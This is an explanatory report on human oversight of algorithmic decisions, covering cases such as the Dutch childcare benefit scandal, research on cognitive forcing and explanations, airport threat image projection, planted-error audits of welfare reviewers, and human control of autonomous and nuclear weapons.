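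### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority had officials review cases, but it still ruined thousands of families. From 2013, a model scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then manually checked the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the official received no explanation of why the model had selected a family.

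The official could, however, look for mistakes in the paperwork, and often found them. The authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had not paid a small part of the childcare costs, or could not document them, lost the whole year's benefit. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could therefore lead to a demand for tens of thousands. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Until then, an official who found a missing receipt was correct under the rules to confirm the alert.

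Reviewers in the Dutch case needed the freedom to depart from the rule more than the ability to spot errors. Green describes the conflict welfare officers face between applying the same rules to everyone and responding to individual circumstances. The Dutch authority had already chosen the strictest possible rule before any official opened a file. The model made this worse by selecting some groups for checks more often than others. If officials check foreign parents more often, they will find more missing receipts among them even if Dutch parents lose just as many.

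The model was only one cause. Many families became victims through group investigations of childminding agencies, in which officials stopped benefits for all of an agency's clients because they suspected some of them of fraud. Officials began those investigations and treated parents as guilty without relying on an algorithm. A parliamentary inquiry described the result as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

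### Why Allegheny differed from Poland

Allegheny's screeners and Poland's advisers were all public employees who saw a score on a screen and had the formal power to disagree with it. But their circumstances differed in at least four ways.

| | Allegheny | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The call, and correct records that the faulty score had missed | An interview that also supplied much of the computer's data |
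| Time | Enough to open the records | Too little for the caseload |
| Discretion | Free to disagree, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Free on paper, but some managers discouraged or prohibited it |
| Professional norms | Staff had made these decisions without a score and treated it as one factor among several | Little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree |

Allegheny had all four advantages, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The mid-Atlantic judges had complete discretion and high status, but most of them made worse predictions than the algorithm, so freedom to disagree is not enough. Allegheny's screeners rejected a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time, so an extra approval step doesn't always stop people from disagreeing. Its effect may depend on whether the supervisor usually approves.

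The kind of error also differed. In Allegheny, someone could find a zero in place of a family's history by opening the right file, whereas a Polish adviser had to judge whether a person would benefit from training, which no file could settle. Allegheny may therefore have succeeded partly because the error was easy to find.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one condition at a time, for example by giving some screeners twice as long per call or hiding the score until they had read the records. Following new staff would also help. The Allegheny data end in December 2017, only sixteen months after the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether screeners who had never done the job without the score would catch as many of its mistakes.

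## What makes human review effective?

Comparing Allegheny with Poland can't establish what a reviewer needs to be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argues that a reviewer must meet all four of its conditions to do that reliably.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How Jonas could lack it |
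|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | He clicks "cancel", but the letter goes out anyway |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to avert it | He can't see Ana's payslip, or doesn't know the rule on back pay |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | After six hours of near-identical alerts, his mind wanders |
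| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | His bonus depends on how much money he recovers |

On this account, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. People seem to feel this too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those with one.

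The EDPS adopted the four conditions in 2025 but replaced self-control with agency, meaning that reviewers must be able to override the system when appropriate. Agency overlaps with causal power and doesn't cover tiredness or distraction, although the EDPS also asks employers to provide healthy hours and enough time per case. Most of its recommendations are for organisations. It asks them to offer stable contracts, train reviewers on examples of the system's failures, and not punish reviewers for overriding it.

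The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues divides knowledge into three steps, which makes it easier to see what went wrong. The information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. If the payslip is missing from the file, Jonas needs access to it. If it is on page 40, he needs a screen that makes it easier to notice. If he reads it without knowing about back pay, he needs training. The three lists largely agree, but this is not independent confirmation, because the EDPS relied on the 2024 paper, which shares some authors with the 2026 framework.

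None of the lists specifies how much power, knowledge or time is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this open because it depends on the setting. An agency therefore has to try remedies and measure whether they work.

### Judging first and forced reflection

Reviewers who see a high score first tend to notice evidence that supports it. An agency can counter this by hiding the score until reviewers have recorded their own judgment. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

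Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Psychologists call these last three methods *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

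| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but people without AI still did much better on those cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forced reflection made people slightly worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67 percent correct instead of 72. Ana's agency should accept that trade-off if a false accusation does more harm than a missed fraud. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay.

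Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that lets its staff choose the most pleasant design may end up with the least safe one.

These participants were online workers choosing ingredients, and results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that, in medicine without AI, training in forcing strategies helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in children in one study but did not reduce medical students' errors in another.

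Judging first is also harder to arrange at Ana's agency than in an experiment. Jonas knows that every claim in his queue triggered an alert, so even with the number 83 hidden, he would still know the most important part of the advice. The agency could mix in claims the model did not flag. If these made up half the queue, he would have twice as many cases to review, but the agency would also learn how much fraud the model misses.

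If the agency records reviewers' judgments before and after they see the AI's score, it can see how the score influences them. Suppose a reviewer often decides to cancel an alert, then changes his mind once he sees the score. An auditor can investigate those cases and find out which judgment was right.

### Explanations

Explanations do not reliably help reviewers find an AI system's mistakes, though agencies often hope they will. In the meal experiment, the people who corrected only 8 percent of the AI's mistakes had all received explanations. The EDPS cites a similar result, in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

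Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In their studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easy. People were less likely to use explanations that were hard to follow. Paying people for good performance also reduced over-reliance. A bonus made no clear difference in the emissions experiment, perhaps because many of the errors required knowledge that participants lacked.

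*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies that fit this account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make people think, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people can probably check a full solution directly.

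The explanation "wages recorded in June" wouldn't help Jonas, because it repeats the mistake. A better one would include the date of the transfer, a warning that the tax file doesn't show when Ana earned the money, and a link to her payslip. Somebody at the agency must find out what is missing from the model's data before writing it.

### Showing uncertainty

The EDPS recommends confidence scores, which could help reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases. But in the meal experiment, participants who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure of its suggestion did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation.

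A confidence score must at least be accurate, so that about 70 of every 100 alerts marked "70 percent" are true. Even then, it reflects only the information the model has. The model at Ana's agency has no data on when she earned her wages, so it could give a wrong result a high score.

Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, which uses uncertainty to choose the cases a person sees. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95 percent. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from this set. The method saves reviewers' time for difficult cases, but no person reviews a case when the set has only one answer, which could happen in Ana's case.

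### Fewer cases per hour

Capping the number of cases gives reviewers time to look for evidence and limits fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners with a high workload. The share of banned objects they found began to drop after ten minutes, at first by 2 percent and then faster. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers knew little about how performance changes over a session, so the 20-minute limit is more a precaution than a measured optimum.

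Too many cases can also lead reviewers to use their time badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and studied participants' experience, so they don't show which strategy catches the most errors.

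If each reviewer could handle at most two alerts an hour, Ana's agency would need ten reviewers instead of two, or would have to drop four-fifths of its alerts. Checking a sample after the letters go out would be cheaper, but the EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by then and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

### A second reviewer

The EU will require two people to confirm some face matches, and other agencies could add a second reviewer voluntarily. The EDPS describes two ways to do this. One person can check the other's decision, which allows time for reflection, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's answer, which prevents the first judgment from influencing the second. The EDPS argues for the benefits of each arrangement but cites no experiment comparing the two.

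Two reviewers who see the same screen are not independent, even if they never speak to each other, so the second may add nothing. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 percent of false alerts. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same alert only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and together they would catch 84 percent. But if 60 percent of false alerts show an obvious sign on the screen, and nobody can recognise the other 40 percent without a payslip, both reviewers will catch the same 60 percent.

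The agency can distinguish these situations by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many both miss. If close to 40 percent of the errors get past both, the agency should give the second reviewer another source. For example, Jonas could read the file while a colleague phones the employer.

The agency also needs a rule for when the reviewers disagree. If either reviewer can cancel an alert and each wrongly cancels 10 percent of true alerts, together they could wrongly cancel 19 percent. If both must agree to cancel, and they miss false alerts independently of each other, they will cancel only 36 percent of false alerts, far fewer than Jonas would alone.

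Adding a second overseer can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between its two overseers, so each might assume the other had checked.

### Power to stop without penalty

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A cancellation that a manager routinely reverses would be another. To give Jonas a real option, the agency should make cancelling an alert at least as easy as confirming it, and let him suspend all letters if he finds a fault that affects many claims.

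Sterz and colleagues also warn that reviewers may let a doubtful output stand if overriding it means filing a report. The agency could avoid this by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or override an output, or by asking for reasons on a random sample of both kinds of decision. It should also keep reviewers out of roles that conflict with oversight, since someone responsible for recovering money, for example, will find it harder to cancel a debt.

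The evidence for protecting reviewers from pressure by managers comes mainly from failures such as Robodebt and Poland's employment offices, where that pressure discouraged careful review. These cases don't show how much an agency would gain by removing it. The drawback is that reviewers will sometimes stop correct decisions, and suspending all letters by mistake could delay hundreds of them.

### Planted threats at the airport

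An agency can try any of these remedies and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Airports routinely measure this with *threat image projection* (TIP). *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener must inspect the bag again without the fake object, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If it didn't, staff examine the bag by hand or test it for explosives. The system also tells screeners when they miss a planted threat.

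The threat image projection (TIP) system records each screener's *hit rate*, the share of planted threats they find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, screeners below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen. TIP is also meant to improve detection by showing screeners more threats, which should counter the tendency to miss rare ones, and by giving them feedback that real bags almost never provide.

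The best evidence that the scores reflect real detection ability comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. The study analysed how 728 screeners at a European airport responded to about 1.2 million planted threats over four years, and compared this with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real banned objects through security. Screeners who found more planted threats were also more likely to pass covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in the share of planted threats found, the odds of passing rose by nearly half, which would take a screener from the average pass rate of 79 percent to roughly 85 percent.

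The scores were higher than the covert test results, so a screener who finds 90 percent of planted threats probably finds a smaller share of real ones. One reason may be that some fakes are too obvious. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images, and about a third showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws can score higher without getting better at finding weapons.

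Screeners' scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent, because a test with scores that high no longer distinguishes good screeners from excellent ones.

They also calculated how many planted threats each screener must see before their scores can be compared. About 100 allowed a rough comparison when the images were difficult enough. A score that has consequences for an individual should be more reliable, and achieving that reliability took an average of 214 planted threats.

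### Planted errors in a welfare office

A welfare office like Ana's could build its own library of invented claims. A specialist would write claims that trigger an alert even though the claimant has done nothing wrong, and include the evidence that proves the claimant's innocence. The software would add them to Jonas's queue with realistic names and scores. It would intercept his decision before any letter went out, then reveal that the case was a test and show him what he had missed. Like airport screeners, reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

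Suppose the agency plants 200 false alerts and its reviewers cancel 120. The catch rate is 60 percent. Chance alone could move this figure, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The reviewers' true catch rate for such cases is therefore probably between 53 and 67 percent. But the average can hide large differences between types of error, so the agency should plant several and count them separately. The 120 catches might look like this:

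| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped amount | 50 | 48 |
| Wages that belong to someone with the same name | 50 | 45 |
| A payment entered twice | 50 | 22 |
| Back pay | 50 | 5 |

The reviewers in this example would be good at spotting two kinds of mistake but would almost always miss the kind that affected Ana. Reminding them to be more careful would not help much. The agency should make the payslip easier to find, teach reviewers the rule on back pay, or replace the tax file.

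The agency must also plant true alerts, which it could base on old cases of proven fraud, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. Buser and colleagues had no such check at the airport because they could not measure false alarms. If reviewers wrongly overrode 20 of 200 planted alerts, the rate would be 10 percent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

If planted cases made up about 3 percent of the queue, as at the airport, reviewers would see 60 a month. At six minutes each, they would take six of the agency's 200 hours, and planting all 400 would take nearly seven months. By then each reviewer would have seen about 100 planted errors. By the airport's standard, that is enough for a rough comparison but too few to justify disciplining anyone. A welfare office would have to establish its own numbers.

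If planted cases make reviewers more alert, normal work benefits too, as long as the agency keeps planting them. However, planted cases test only the reviewer. To test the whole process, the agency could run a covert test in which a volunteer submits an invented claim and goes through every step, including the appeal.

### A short test for auditors

The EDPS called in 2025 for standard measures of how well oversight works. Gaube and colleagues note that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into tests. An auditor can still learn a good deal from four measures. The figures below describe two invented offices.

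| Measure | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 120 of 200 (60%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| True alerts wrongly cancelled | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Typical time per case | 11 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Successful appeals that relied on evidence already in the file | 3 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The auditor should start by comparing the first two rows. Reviewers who cancel alerts at random will cancel the same share of false and true ones. Office A's reviewers can clearly tell the two apart, but there is no sign that Office B's can. They cancel 6 percent of false alerts and 5 percent of true ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

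Time per case helps explain the result. The auditor can time an experienced officer reviewing some files properly and compare that with the reviewers' times. If opening and reading a payslip alone takes three minutes, reviewers who finish a case in 40 seconds can't have read it. A long review proves less, because someone can spend 11 minutes studying the same wrong record.

Appeals provide a check on real cases. The auditor should look at why each appeal succeeded, because a reviewer could have caught an error that was visible in the file but perhaps not one that came to light later. Appeals miss many errors, so the auditor should also reinvestigate a random sample of confirmed decisions.

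Office A passes this test, but its review may still be too weak for the system it oversees. In the earlier example, a fraud model produced 900 true and 4,950 false alerts. At Office A's catch rate, reviewers would still accuse 1,980 honest people, about 71 percent of everyone accused. An auditor who found this should tell the agency to correct its data, raise its threshold or stop using the model, even if its reviewers are conscientious.

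## Which decisions should still need a human?

Reviewers who do well in an audit can still make decisions worse. This is most likely when the system is more accurate than they are, because they then have few errors to correct and many correct proposals they might wrongly reject. The fact that people sometimes catch mistakes isn't enough to justify human review in these cases, so it can't justify requiring a human in every decision.

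### When review does more harm than good

Reviewing a proposal is worthwhile on average if

p·q·L > (1 − p)·r·M + c

- p is the chance that the system's proposal is wrong
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- L is the loss this prevents
- r is the chance that the reviewer wrongly overrides a correct proposal
- M is the loss this causes
- c is the cost of the review, including delay

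Suppose a system is wrong 2 percent of the time. Its reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors but wrongly override 1 percent of correct proposals, and each wrong decision costs €10,000. On average, review prevents 0.02 × 0.4 × 10,000 = €80 of losses per case and causes 0.98 × 0.01 × 10,000 = €98. The net loss is €18 per case, not counting the reviewers' pay.

If the reviewers see only doubtful cases, of which 20 percent are wrong, the gain rises to €800 per case and the harm falls to €80. With these reviewers, review breaks even when about 2.4 percent of proposals are wrong, or 3.7 percent if each review costs €50. The table shows the effect on 10,000 cases, assuming that the 500 most doubtful ones contain half of the system's 200 errors.

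| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct proposals spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review every case | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| Review the 500 most doubtful | 40 | 4 | 164 |

The result also depends on how bad each mistake is. If accusing an honest person does twice as much harm as missing a fraud, L is €20,000, and reviewing every accusation gains €160 per case and does €98 of harm. An engineer can estimate p, but deciding how many missed frauds are as bad as one false accusation is a political choice. An agency can also raise q, for example by giving reviewers the payslip, so a bad result may be a reason to improve the review before dropping it.

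### Systems that defer to people

Computer scientists have built systems that learn when to hand a case over to a person. The simplest ones hand over every case where their confidence falls below a threshold. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel pointed out that this rule ignores how well the person would decide. Their system also learns from the person's past decisions, and defers when the person is likely to do better than it would on that kind of case. In tests with simulated decision-makers, this could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased.

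The reviewer's skill matters because cases that are hard for a system are often hard for people too. If reviewers wrongly override 10 percent of the correct proposals in doubtful cases, instead of 1 percent, the harm rises to €800 per case and cancels the gain.

Deferral also does not catch errors the system makes with high confidence. In the last row of the table, 100 errors remain among the 9,500 cases that nobody reviews. Ana's alert could easily be one of them, since nothing in the model's data would lower its confidence. An agency that uses deferral therefore needs to investigate a random sample of the unreviewed cases.

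### Reasons that don't fit the formula

Even an excellent deferral system would decide most cases by generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that this excludes *individual justice*, which requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to others. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes individual justice as the view that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals. If Ana had missed a deadline because her father was dying, and the agency's data had no field for that, more data of the same kind wouldn't help the system take it into account. Jonas could listen to her and decide whether the reason should count.

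Like algorithms, experienced officials compare people with earlier cases, so a human decision makes individual justice possible but doesn't guarantee it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms are not ready for the moral and emotional side of decisions about people, and may never be. They also warn that automated decisions often neglect whatever is hard to quantify. But they add that people are often bad at reviewing an algorithm's output, so adding a human reviewer may not bring the neglected information back.

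Binns also warns that agencies may apply human judgment unevenly. Deferral would do this by design. A person would review a claimant with unusual data, while a claimant who closely resembled past fraudsters would be refused automatically, even if she had the better excuse.

The state also owes people reasons when it takes away their income or liberty. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the judge or caseworker who uses the system. Ji thinks researchers should also ask whether the affected person still has a chance to understand, question and reshape the decision, which an override rate doesn't measure. Someone who hears Ana's appeal could give her that chance after the letter has gone out, as long as the agency can still undo the harm.

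The formula is less suitable for harm that can't be undone. It lets €10,000 saved in one case make up for €10,000 lost in another, which is reasonable for benefits that an agency can repay, but much less so if the state kills someone or takes a child from its parents. One could enter a huge figure for L, but the formula would still count delay only as a cost, even though waiting before an irreversible act also gives new evidence time to arrive.

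Finally, one fault in a model can cause the same error thousands of times. Suppose back pay causes false alerts, and reviewers recognise it as the cause in only 10 percent of them. If each alert is an independent chance to notice, reviewers have a 99.5 percent chance of recognising the cause at least once in 50 such alerts. If the agency then stops all the letters and replaces the tax file, that one discovery prevents far more harm than p·q·L would imply. But reviewers could find the fault by checking a sample, so this is a reason for people to check the system, not to approve every case.

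### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned treatment, and effects on society as a whole. He concludes that none justifies a general right. He thinks people should have a right to a good system instead.

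Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Human decision-makers then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A hurried official who goes through a claimant's failings may humiliate them more than an impersonal machine would. He points out that nobody has a right to mercy, which some people may hope to get from a human.

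A case that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil seems to support human review. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was wrongly refused federal housing assistance because of an automated background check, and the error was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes the case seriously, but in an essay for Psyche he warns that individual appeals can also add errors. He imagines that most appeals against school grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If officials give in to these parents, more grades will be wrong than before.

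Huq would therefore give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". They could enforce this right in court, and it would include due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decision-makers may fade.

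This right would help Ana only if a court looked separately at people in her position. A model can be well calibrated, with confidence scores that are accurate on average, and still be wrong about nearly everyone who received back pay. To prove that, Ana would need statistics she doesn't have, but an official with her payslip could clear her in minutes, so she would benefit from having both rights.

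Huq would exclude machines from decisions for which there is nothing suitable to predict, and from those that involve ethical or morally charged judgments. This brings him closer to Binns than the title of his article suggests. Their remaining disagreement is largely about which decisions are moral ones. A single case can raise both factual questions, such as when Ana earned her wages, and moral ones, such as whether a claimant who made an honest mistake should lose a year's benefit. An algorithm may be better than most judges at predicting who will miss a court date, but it can't settle how high the risk must be to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted.

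### What people consider fair

Democratic governments also have reason to care whether citizens accept a procedure. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate ways of deciding where police should search people, which students a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures in all three settings, without learning the outcome. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

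| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official who always analyses the case as well as using the algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred an official who did a full analysis with the algorithm's help, largely because they expected this procedure to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why they least liked using the algorithm alone. But the differences were small, and every procedure scored above the scale's midpoint of 4.

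In the third row, participants knew that the official usually followed the algorithm without analysing the case, yet they rated the procedure about as fair as a decision by an official alone. The small difference was not statistically significant. Review that is close to rubber-stamping may therefore satisfy the public, so popularity is a poor way to judge it. However, the participants were online workers reading short descriptions, and they might have felt differently if they had lost a school place.

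Earlier studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise give mixed results. In some, people thought a human judge was fairer than an algorithm. In others, students preferred an algorithm to a university admissions committee, and public employees thought algorithms were fairer for simple tasks but humans were fairer for complex ones. In one experiment, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after they saw a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. People seem to compare the machine with the particular official they expect to face, so these studies don't support a general demand for human decisions.

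### Weapons with limits set in advance

Wood (2026) argues that commanders who are out of the loop can still control weapons, and remain responsible for them, through limits they set before launch. Requiring a person to approve every attack, Wood points out, would force armed forces to give up missile defences they have used for decades. On this view, a machine only carries out a process and makes no decisions. A weapon is under meaningful human control if the person who releases it understands it well enough to foresee what it will do and restrict it accordingly.

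Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars by radar, sound and vibration, but can't reliably tell tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander could also limit its range, have it switch itself off after an hour, or require several sensors to agree before it attacks. If it still hit a bulldozer, the commander would be responsible for knowingly taking that risk, as a soldier would be for throwing a grenade into a building that might contain civilians.

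Nobody can foresee everything that will matter during an attack, such as a farmer working at night or a tank's crew trying to surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that autonomous weapons could respond to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood replies that the law has never required this of a weapon. An artillery shell can't respond to its surroundings either, and soldiers who fire one carelessly are misusing a weapon they control.

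The comparison with a shell is most convincing for short attacks in a small area. If a civilian vehicle has a 1 percent chance of entering the area in any hour, the risk is 1 percent for a one-hour mission but about 21 percent over 24 hours. Wood accepts that commanders need to take more precautions as the distance in time and space grows, and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

Limits can also be wrong from the start. For example, overly broad criteria contributed to the Patriot shooting down the British Tornado. Wood explains how a commander can be responsible for such a mistake, but holding the commander responsible doesn't protect the airmen. Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith.

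Wood is more worried about decision-support systems. Someone who plans an autonomous attack has to think in advance about who might be nearby, but an officer who sees a recommendation first may simply defer to it. If so, a commander who releases a tightly limited weapon could have more control than an officer who approves each name on a list after 20 seconds. DiNapoli (2026), an American military lawyer, reaches a related conclusion in *The End of the Loop*, arguing that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is in the loop and require meaningful control at several stages of a system's development and use.

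### Nuclear launch

The case for requiring a human decision is strongest for nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected by high clouds had triggered the warnings.

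Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning system came from outside it. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. But he later said he had not been certain, and he thought colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. He had no authority to launch anything, so his superiors might also have stopped a mistake. His case shows how valuable a sceptical human can be, but not how often the person on duty will be sceptical.

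The formula also gives a strong case for review here. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every warning of one will be false, so if a system proposed retaliation whenever it detected an attack, p would be close to 1, and L could be millions of lives. Dismissing a real warning could be disastrous too, but a country with nuclear-armed submarines could still retaliate later, so it has less need to act within minutes.

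Some strategists disagree about the need for speed. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles might leave an American president too little time to respond, and proposed considering an automated system with responses chosen in advance. These preset responses would face the same objection as Wood's limits, with far worse consequences if the planners had overlooked something.

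In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, however, and provides no way to check whether either country complies.

American rules have gone further, but most are easy to change. A White House framework from 2024, which DiNapoli quotes, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A president can replace such a framework without Congress's approval. Under the defence act for 2025, it is American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's decision, but this is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

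The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would categorically ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions. A bipartisan group in Congress tried to pass such a ban in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft does not include the ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June 2026. The defence bill was not yet law on 8 December, the date of the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

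The 2024 framework covered both the information that reaches the president and the launch itself, whereas the Senate committee's ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate a weapon. Under the ban, a president could still have only minutes to decide based on an AI system's warning, assessment of the attack and list of targets. If all three relied on the same faulty satellite data, the president would be in much the same position as an officer approving a strike from an outdated record. American early-warning practice guards against this with dual phenomenology, which means seeking confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar. A law that requires a human to decide would protect more people if it also required such independent evidence.

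## How does human review serve democratic control?

People defend human review as a way to keep the state's power under democratic control, even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. A person who reviews individual decisions contributes less than the usual defence suggests to each of three forms of control: having someone who can answer for a decision, having someone who can refuse to take part in an abuse, and letting citizens decide, through the bodies they elect, which systems the state may use at all.

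### Who answers for the decision

Political scientists describe parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation. In *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000), Kaare Strøm traces it from voters to members of parliament, then to the head of government, ministers and civil servants. Each link delegates power to the next and can hold it accountable. A voter can complain to her member of parliament, who can question the minister, who can demand an explanation from the agency. If voters dislike the answer, they can remove the government.

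A nominal reviewer lets everyone in this chain avoid explaining the decision. The minister says a trained official approved every letter, Jonas says the score was high, and the software's developer says the score was only a recommendation. All three statements are true, but nobody has explained why the agency relied on a tax file that doesn't show when people earned their wages. Only Jonas's name is on Ana's letter, although the officials who chose that file and set the threshold did more to cause it than he did.

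Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame, draws on accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse. Early accounts blamed them, although they hadn't designed the panel that misled them.

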